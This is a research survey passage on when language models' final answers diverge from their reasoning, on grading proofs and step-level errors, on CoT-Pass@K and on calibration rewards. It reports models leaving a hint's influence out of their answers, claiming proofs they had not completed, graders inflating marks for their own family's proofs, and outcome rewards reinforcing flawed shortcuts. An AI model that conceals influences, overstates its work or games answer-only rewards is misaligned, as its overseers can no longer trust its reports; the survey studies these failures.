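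### Logic problems with unfamiliar operators

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, used logic problems in which a program can check every step. A logical operator such as AND takes two true-or-false values and returns a single true-or-false value. The prompt defined an operator by listing its result for all four combinations of inputs. The problems used four standard operators, four less common ones with invented names, and ZENT, an invented name for the standard operator XOR.

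One of the operators with invented names is BLIF, which returns True only when the first value is True and the second is False. In a short problem, A = True, B = False and C = True, and the task is to evaluate (A BLIF B) BLIF C. The first step, True BLIF False, gives True. The second step, True BLIF True, gives False, so the answer is False. Longer problems have up to ten such steps, with 50 problems per operator at each length.

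At seven steps, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one came to True, but Claude then answered False. It never made the opposite error, which suggests a bias towards "False" rather than random slips. Length alone doesn't explain the errors, because Claude made only five at eight steps and three at ten. Errors of this kind also occurred when the chains mixed several operators instead of repeating one, making up 17 of Claude's 19 errors there.

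Rao and colleagues put each of the 31 chains into a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30. This confirms that the chains ended in the right value and that a model could read it there. But the new question was specifically about the last step, so the check doesn't show why Claude hadn't used that value the first time.

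They also repeated the seven-step problems at three temperatures, with 900 runs at each. Claude made this kind of error in 57 runs at temperature 0, 53 at 0.5 and 51 at 1.0, or about 6% each time. The original 31 errors all came from runs at temperature 0. When Claude attempted those problems again at the same temperature, it repeated the error 46% of the time, about seven times the average rate. Some problems evidently make the error more likely, but a second run would have avoided it more than half the time.

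A different prompt removed the errors by giving Claude a form to fill in. At each step, Claude had to take the innermost expression, find the matching row of the operator's table and write down the result. The form ended with a line for the final answer. On a new set of 300 seven-step problems, Claude made 34 errors with the ordinary prompt and none with the form. The earlier 31 errors came from a separate run with different values and a different selection of operators, so they aren't the baseline for this comparison.

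Rao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the step-by-step look-up. However, in all 34 errors, Claude already had the right value at the last step, so more careful steps don't obviously explain the improvement. The line for the final answer may have helped just as much. The ordinary prompt had told Claude to answer with only "True" or "False", but it wrote several hundred tokens of working. An experiment that added only the answer line would show which change mattered.

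### Whether reasoning-trained models make this error

Claude Sonnet 4 probably ran here without extended thinking, the mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Rao and colleagues group it with the standard models, which they ran at temperature 0, while they left the reasoning models at their default temperature. Claude's wrong responses were also short, at about 348 tokens. The 31 errors are therefore evidence about ordinary chain of thought rather than the long reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

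The experiment included two reasoning-trained models. OpenAI's o3-mini made two errors in 4,500 problems. QwQ-32B made 35 errors in 450 problems at seven steps, slightly more than Claude, and 49 at ten steps. But Rao and colleagues report checking the written steps only for Claude's errors, so QwQ-32B may have made mistakes in its reasoning. The researchers also didn't record how long QwQ-32B's responses were, so some may have reached the 8,192-token limit set for reasoning models on the longer problems.

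Output limits can cause large drops in accuracy that have nothing to do with reasoning. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o got 98% of five-step XOR problems right but only 44% of the ZENT problems, although the two operators are identical. GPT-4o wrote an average of 357 tokens on ZENT problems and far fewer on XOR, so the limit cut off many ZENT responses before they reached an answer. When Rao and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, accuracy on ZENT rose to 100%. Across the models, the short limit produced false drops of 30 to 54 percentage points.

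A response cut off by the token limit can easily be mistaken for a mismatch between steps and answer, because it contains sound steps but no right answer. Raising the limit doesn't entirely prevent this. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, and the models still ran out more often on AIME problems with reasoning on than with it off. Tests for mismatches therefore need to count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

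### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer line

Researchers can also create a mismatch on purpose to see which part of the text the model follows. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took worked solutions to grade-school word problems, each ending in a line such as "The answer is 24", and made four versions of each by pairing right or wrong steps with a right or wrong answer line. A model then read the question and the solution and gave its own answer.

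| Steps | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line mattered much more than the steps. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer 56% of the time and Qwen3-8B 65% of the time. Correct steps still helped in the last two rows, raising accuracy by 38 percentage points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. Garcia puts the effect of the steps in the larger model at about one percentage point, but that is the difference between the first two rows, where accuracy was close to 100% either way.

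Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it was in a heading above the question. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time even when it had generated the rest of the solution itself.

When correct steps were followed by a wrong final answer, larger models were less likely to repeat it. Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. Reasoning training did not visibly protect models at the small end of the range, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated the wrong answer 98% of the time.

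### How the answer line distorts tests of reasoning

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning matters by corrupting part of it, for example by changing numbers or swapping plus for minus, and measuring how far accuracy falls. If corrupting a step does no harm, they may conclude that the model didn't need it. Garcia ran this test on Qwen2.5-3B, first on the original solutions and then on solutions without the answer line:

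| Part of the solution corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

In the first column of results, only corrupting the last third of the reasoning greatly lowered accuracy, mainly because that third contained the answer line. Without that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. For another set of problems, whose solutions never restated the answer, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy far more. It cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

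The test also does not show that a model could have skipped the early steps when writing the solution. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its reasoning and asked for an answer, the model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end. It needed the steps to find the answer, even though a model reading the finished text could ignore them and copy the last line.

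Garcia recommends testing the model without any reasoning, recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting each part of the chain in turn. Testing without reasoning identifies problems that the model can solve from the question alone, where corrupting the reasoning would have little effect on accuracy.

### Findings left out of the final answer

A final answer can also misrepresent the reasoning by leaving things out. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call a final answer an "unfaithful conclusion" when it contradicts, ignores or only partly reflects the reasoning before it. Their main example comes from the 24 game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The prompt asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list all its attempts, but it listed only a small subset of the many combinations it had tried.

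This kind of omission doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong, but it misleads users who rely on the list to see which possibilities the model has ruled out. Lu and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for the final result rather than for an accurate summary, and that recent text influences the summary too strongly. They tested how completely six reasoning models searched for solutions, but didn't measure how often unfaithful conclusions occurred.

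*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that open reasoning models often mention an influence in their reasoning but omit it from their answer. The paper tested them on prompts that contained a hint towards a particular answer. In 55.4% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned it and the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5% of cases. When the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, DeepSeek-V3.2 left it out of its answer in 80 of 82 cases.

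### Continuing past a correct solution

A model can also have the right answer in its reasoning and then abandon it. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on problems from the 2024 AIME with two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (7 and 70 billion parameters) and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. They interrupted each chain of thought at many points and inserted a complete correct solution, including the answer. The insertion usually began with "Alternatively", so it read like the model's own next idea.

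The three models often kept reasoning, questioned or dropped the solution, and ended with a wrong answer. On one especially hard problem, none of them confidently reached the correct answer, 315. In one attempt, the model accepted 315 only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, writing that it might be correct "given the time I have". Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues report how many extra tokens the models wrote on each problem, but not an overall rate of wrong final answers.

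This seems to conflict with the experiment by Liao and colleagues, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B nearly always succeeded after a correct opening. But the model had written that opening itself, so it could already solve those problems. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues supplied solutions whether or not the model could have found them. There is some reason for a model to keep looking when it can't follow a solution, and a model that accepted every inserted solution would accept wrong ones too. Inserting wrong solutions as well would have shown whether the models could distinguish them from correct ones.

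The result also seems to be the opposite of Garcia's, where small models copied a stated answer even when the steps contradicted it. The main difference is that Garcia's models had to answer right after reading the solution, while these models could continue reasoning. A stated answer appears to have the most influence when the model must give its final answer immediately after reading it.

Reasoning models have many opportunities to change their answers before they finish. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five of these models and found that 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the point at which the model, if stopped, would first have given its eventual final answer. This doesn't show how often models abandon a correct answer, because the calculation is based only on the answer they ended with.

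### How often reasoning models contradict their reasoning

In the most recent measurement, *Seeing Is Not Checking* (November 2026), Lyu, Shi and Wang tested ten open reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on questions about images. They began each model's reasoning with a false statement about the image, for example that a bathroom's walls were blue, and used only questions that the model could otherwise answer. They then compared the answer stated in the reasoning with the final answer in 24,451 responses.

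The reasoning settled on the right answer but the final answer switched to the false one in only 22 responses. The true number may be higher, because only 34% of the chains of thought, about 8,300, stated an explicit answer to compare with the final one. Of these, 2,914 settled on the false answer. If nearly all the others settled on the right one, the final answer switched in about 0.4% of them.

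When a final answer departed from the reasoning, it corrected an error far more often than it introduced one. Of the 2,914 responses whose reasoning had settled on the false answer, 742, or about a quarter, still ended with the right one. The rate ranged from 3% for one model to 47% for another. When a model corrected the error, it typically started the task again after its reasoning and answered from the image. Starting again may not fully explain the corrections, because *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models could still recover from corrupted reasoning after the researchers removed the question.

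Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result with text in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed with it. Six open reasoning models often failed to follow the new conclusion. Reasoning models usually write a short explanation between their reasoning and their final answer, and it often contained new reasoning. Xiong and colleagues point out that departing from the conclusion can improve accuracy when the conclusion is wrong, but it also means that someone who monitors only the reasoning can't be sure what the model will answer.

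Some reinforcement learning makes mismatches between a model's reasoning and its final answer more common. *VIDEOP2R* (2025) examined models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract an answer from the reasoning and compare it with the final answer. The two differed in under 5% of responses after training by imitation, but in at least 16% for two models then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward checked only the final option, so a model could argue for "right", choose "left" and receive full reward if "left" was correct. These rates therefore include correct answers given after incorrect reasoning. A model trained with separate rewards for describing the video and for answering had notably fewer mismatches.

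The share of answers inconsistent with the reasoning can be much higher among wrong answers. *CLARity* (2025) reports that 365 of 878 wrong answers (42%) were inconsistent in one set of results after reinforcement learning. Not all of these followed correct reasoning. In some, the model ruled out every option and then chose one anyway. In others, it found several options plausible but selected only some of them. The paper's "dissociated" answers, in which the reasoning names one option as correct but the model selects an unrelated one, are the closest match to Claude's logic errors.

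Directly rewarding agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer seems to help. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that GRPO raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images and videos but made the reasoning and the answer agree less often. The paper's alternative method keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and rewards the model for choosing the same correct option again. This restored the agreement, and accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO on video questions and 1.5 points higher on mathematics.

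Reasoning can also fail to support the answer without contradicting it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the stated answer from each chain of thought and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it from the rest, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two results agreed. Training made the reasoning sufficient less often on 17 of the 40 tasks.

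They also cut the reasoning short at every token and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. After training, it hardly changed on 18 tasks, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before reasoning. Where both measures ended up very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better. On these tasks, a user would learn little from the steps about whether to trust the answer, even if the steps were correct.

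## Grading the reasoning separately from the answer

A test that marks only final answers gives a lucky guess the same credit as a complete proof, and gives nothing for a sound argument that ends in a slip. Suppose experts read 100 responses and mark the reasoning and the answer separately, with these invented results:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sound | 50 | 5 | 55 |
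| Reasoning flawed | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 100 responses, 75 have right answers but only 55 have sound reasoning. Flawed reasoning accompanies 25 of the right answers, and sound reasoning accompanies 5 of the wrong ones. If those two counts were swapped, accuracy would be 55% and 75 responses would have sound reasoning. The gap between the two rates always equals the share of responses with right answers and flawed reasoning minus the share with wrong answers and sound reasoning. If both counts were 15, both rates would be 65%, but 30 responses would still have either a right answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning.

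On hard mathematics problems, language models often reach the right answer with flawed reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) had people check solutions by language models of the time. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share was higher on more difficult problems for every model.

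### How the question format rewards guesses

If a model can solve a share s of the questions on a test and guesses at random among K options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/K

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 64% with eleven options, 68% with five, and 80% on true-or-false questions. Real models don't guess at random, so the distortion can be larger and can go in either direction.

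Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, put 300 grade-school word problems and 300 deduction puzzles to five ordinary models in several formats. People read the responses and counted the reasoning as right only if every step was right. Some results on the word problems were:

| Model | Format | Right answer chosen | Reasoning right |
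|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Short answer | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Five options, "Something else" always right | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 7B | Short answer | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 7B | True or false, "True" always right | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 7B | True or false, "False" always right | 10.0% | 45.7% |

GPT-3.5 reasoned equally well in both formats but rarely chose "Something else", so the multiple-choice score greatly understated its reasoning. Gemma answered "True" to nearly everything, so it would score 54% on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, little better than guessing.

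A model can also make a small arithmetic error and still pick the right option because that option is closest to its result. When "Something else" is the right option, almost any wrong result leads to it, since the result matches none of the other options. On the deduction puzzles, GPT-4o chose "Something else" correctly 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly only 41.8% of the time.

### Experts grade the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

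By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on AIME, which grades only the final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a harder competition for school students that requires full proofs, so there is no short answer to guess.

Each of the six problems was worth seven points, for a total of 42, with partial credit for significant progress. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one for each problem, based on solutions they had verified. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four graders marked the proofs, with two working independently on each problem. All four had experience at or near the level of a national olympiad team. They saw the finished proofs but not the chains of thought.

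The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 points or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The top four may have had slight advantages, because the graders partly knew which models had written those proofs and three of the four came out after the problems had become public.

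The models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, both by o3, which stated that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. Common faults were making unjustified leaps, dismissing crucial steps as trivial, and assuming that a pattern in a few small cases held generally. Guessing from small cases often works when only the final number is graded, which may be one reason high AIME scores didn't carry over to proofs. Most models also tried the same wrong strategy on every attempt, so comparing attempts would not have exposed the error.

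Problem 5 asked for all positive integers k with a certain property. The reasoning model QwQ correctly deduced that every even number has it, but put only "2" in the box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training in which the reward depends on a boxed answer.

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so these scores don't show how many of a model's right AIME answers had flawed reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) made a more direct comparison by asking for proofs on problems from final-answer benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, while o3 lost almost 30%. Final-answer accuracy can therefore overstate one model's reasoning far more than another's. Models may also score higher because they have seen the problems before, and *MathArena* (2025) found strong signs of this for the 2024 AIME.

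Current models do far better at proofs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 earned 95% of the points on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the next level up, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four proofs for each of the six problems. A panel of three models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each full marks. The total was 42 out of 42 points, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 29. Cline (2026), a company that makes a coding agent, also reports a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol, from graders who didn't know which model had written each proof.

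The human marks are the stronger evidence for Opus 5. They also confirm that the panel was right about those six proofs, but all six were correct, so the marks can't show whether the panel would have caught an incorrect one.

### What expert grading requires, and how models compare as graders

Expert graders can give credit for an unexpected method and notice when a proof leaves something out. But expert grading is slow and expensive because it requires qualified people and, for consistent marks, a detailed rubric. This is especially true at research level, where OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

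Experts also disagree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and inserted subtle errors that matched deductions in the marking scheme, such as applying a lemma without justification. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting proofs. They gave the same mark on 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This measure counts a three-point disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-point one.

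The models agreed less well with the human grades. Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, agreement stayed below 0.70, a level that some researchers consider acceptable for automated scoring in education. Without either, the best result was 0.53, since the grader then also has to work out a solution. Most of the errors were grades that were too high. On a single attempt with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 2.24, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few.

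A majority vote over 16 gradings raised agreement by only about 5% over a single grading. Ospanov and colleagues did better by having the model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair each one was. The method gives more ratings to grades that look promising or have few ratings so far. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. However, the method needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a new result.

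Models were much worse graders in early 2025. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. Some of the average totals, out of 42, were:

| Author of the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
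| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. Scaling its marks down wouldn't have fixed them, because it also gave its highest score to QwQ, one of the weakest models. The researchers suggest that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the grader to interpret. o4-mini's marks were closest to the experts', but it favoured proofs by OpenAI models, giving them 41.3% more points than the experts' marks would justify.

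Pass-or-fail judgments seem to be easier. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 was 90.8% accurate at judging whether proofs were correct, about as accurate as people. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that human judges accepted 43% of the proofs in the corpus, so a grader that rejected every proof would be right 57% of the time. The lower agreement that Ospanov and colleagues found is compatible with this result, because their graders had to choose among eight marks and the errors in their proofs were subtle by design.

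### Models judging their own justifications

Models may be least reliable when checking their own work, which developers often have them do. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that models in the corpus were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. Mei and colleagues also used copies of the original model as reviewers, but asked them only how confident they were in the answer. A stricter test is to have a model put a flaw in its own work on purpose, then see whether it recognises the flaw.

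Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tried this with ten models. In one test, a model had to write a right answer with a wrong justification. The same model then judged, in a separate prompt, whether the justification was valid. The researchers corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

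The models' average score was 0.58. If chance agreement is one half, as for a yes-or-no judgment, they recognised the flaw in their own justification about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.24 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance. Models did worst when the answer was right but the justification was incomplete, averaging −0.08, so they could apparently recognise a false reason more often than a missing one.

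These figures measure agreement between a model's two roles, and nobody checked the justifications independently. If a model was asked to write an invalid justification, wrote a valid one instead, and then correctly called it valid, it would count as inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee reliability, and the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical errors that doctors had identified, though this is a correlation across only ten models.

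### Finding the first wrong step

A mark for a whole solution doesn't show where the reasoning failed. In *ProcessBench*, a model reads a step-by-step solution and must name the first wrong step or confirm that every step is right. There are 3,400 solutions, and people have marked the first error in each flawed one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) scores models separately on correct and flawed solutions, so a model can't do well by accepting everything. On a flawed solution, a model gets credit only if it names the first wrong step.

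*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open model when the benchmark appeared, found errors about as well as GPT-4o but less well than o1-mini. Process reward models, which developers train specifically to score steps, often did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. The process reward models generalised poorly to problems harder than those in the standard training sets.

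*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a more demanding successor. Its solutions come from frontier models working on very hard open-ended problems, with no errors inserted deliberately, so that the mistakes would resemble those a grader meets in practice. It also marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, and each later step follows correctly from the one before. The correct answer in *ProcessBench* would be "4", while in *Hard2Verify* steps 4 to 10 would all count as wrong.

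Step-level grading requires people to annotate long solutions and agree on what counts as an error. It can also miss a flaw in an argument whose steps are all true but which leaves out an essential one. In a long chain of thought, a model often tries an idea, rejects it and starts again, so the text can contain a false step even though the argument the model finally relies on is sound.

Errors in the reasoning steps can become less common during RLVR even though the reward ignores them. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used a grader model to look for derivation errors in 80 responses from before training and 80 from after. The share with errors fell from 85% to 47.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also fell for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 95% to 61%, but this doesn't indicate better reasoning, because 96% of that model's responses after training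 contained no reasoning strategy that the grader could identify, and the grader found no error-free derivation in any of the 80.

### Counting only right answers with sound reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR improves reasoning or only makes existing solutions more frequent. RLVR raises the chance of a right answer on one attempt. But when the base model and its RLVR-trained version each get many attempts, the base model often catches up and may overtake the trained version on pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. Some researchers conclude from this that RLVR teaches the model nothing new.

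Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*: base models reach many of their right answers through flawed reasoning. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and a model grader approves the reasoning. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, then

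CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (number of ways to choose K of the G − D other attempts) ÷ (number of ways to choose K of all G attempts)

If 4 of a model's 16 attempts have the right answer and the grader approves the reasoning in only one of those 4, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 graded each chain of thought several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model clearly outscored the base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. When the model was getting nearly all of the easier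 training questions right, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

They also explain why a reward for answers alone could improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and a share p of the rollouts is sound. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

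flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the averages are about +1.0 and −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

This argument is about flawed reasoning on average. In the example, 41% of all rollouts are right, so training would at first reinforce a faulty shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Training would discourage the shortcut only once overall accuracy had passed 60%, and would never discourage a shortcut that always gave the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce flawed reasoning when their assumption fails.

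CoT-Pass@K is only as good as its grader. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this with 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models. A program made four altered copies of each:

1. It changed one number in the middle of the solution and left the answer right.
2. It deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and kept the right answer.
3. It changed only the final answer.
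4. It changed the answer everywhere it appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support the wrong one.

Three graders, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, judged every copy. They accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the copies with one number changed, so in effect they missed the change. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The two larger graders rejected many solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, but accepted more when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' grader accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning agreed with them.

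Two of these edits may be slightly unfair to the graders. One wrong number in a long solution can look like a typo, and a solution may be complete without its last quarter because reasoning models often write much more after reaching their answer. Even so, a grader that checks every step should have detected many of the changed numbers.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that pass@K exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for newer ones. They conclude that CoT-Pass@K adds almost nothing for current models. The smaller gap could also mean that newer models reason better, and the two explanations are hard to separate while the graders miss errors. CoT-Pass@K grades the reasoning only when the answer is right, so a grader that looked only at the answer would have left no gap for any model. The graders must therefore have rejected some Qwen2.5 solutions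 for something other than the answer.

The finding about RLVR therefore depends on whether those objections were justified. Wen and colleagues themselves read many, but not all, of the base model's solutions and confirmed serious flaws. Some apparent failures may also come from the grader's token limit. A solution can lose its majority with no votes against it if the grader runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

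### Proofs that a computer checks

A program can check a formal proof without relying on a grader's judgment. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, and the program verifies that every step follows by the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true.

However, the formal theorem may not be the intended one. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO asks for a proof that there is a number N such that, for every odd n greater than N, certain digits are all larger than a given value. If the formal version mistakenly lets N depend on n, choosing N equal to n leaves no case to check, and the computer will accept this trivial proof. So a person who understands both the problem and the formal language still has to read the formal statement.

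Formal checking also gives no partial credit. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor error can make the program reject an otherwise valid proof, and that the method makes little use of models' skill with ordinary language. Someone who has only a proof in ordinary language must first translate it into a formal one, and a failed translation doesn't show that the original was wrong. The method doesn't apply to most questions outside mathematics and software, because they have no formal statement to prove.

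### Whether the reasoning is valid and whether it caused the answer

All four methods test whether the written reasoning is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and support the conclusion, but not whether it caused the model's answer. A model that has memorised that 17 × 24 = 408 could write out a correct multiplication that has no influence on its answer. Conversely, a model might make two sign errors that cancel out and reach the right answer through invalid reasoning.

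A valid proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, however the model found it. The cause of the model's answer matters to someone who wants to predict how the model will answer the next question, or who reads its reasoning to find out what it is relying on.

Researchers can test for causation by replacing the reasoning, as Yaldiz and colleagues did, or by cutting it short at every token, as Yu and colleagues did. The measure that Yu and colleagues used, the causal importance of reasoning, is

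(1/T) × sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k of them, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 from the first token onwards, the causal importance is zero. If its probability is 0.05 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the second half, the causal importance is about 0.25 (using natural logarithms).

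In an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, RLVR lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, for example, the trained model wrote out equations and calculated an intersection, and its answer depended on that work. On matrix puzzles, it tended to write a vague plan and skip the operations.

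The loss was avoidable. Causal importance rose during RLVR when the model was first trained on a small set of good worked examples. Adding one reward for causal importance and another for reasoning from which a second model could infer the answer improved both properties without lowering accuracy. Neither reward depends on whether the steps are correct, so a model could earn both with a clear but invalid argument.

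## Rewarding models for accurate confidence

Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't discourage confident errors, so the obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on its stated confidence too. Several research groups have done this with small open models and greatly reduced the models' calibration error, but they disagree about whether it makes the answers less accurate.

### Subtracting the squared error of the confidence

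Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between q and that outcome:

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

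p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

When the probability p of a correct answer is 0.7, a model that states 0.7 confidence receives an average reward of 0.49, while a model that claims certainty receives 0.40. Ordinary RLVR would give both models an average reward of 0.7.

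Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which is positive if the answer has any chance of being right and grows with p. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of zero avoids the penalty, but its reward is exactly 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

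Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), so an honest report earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

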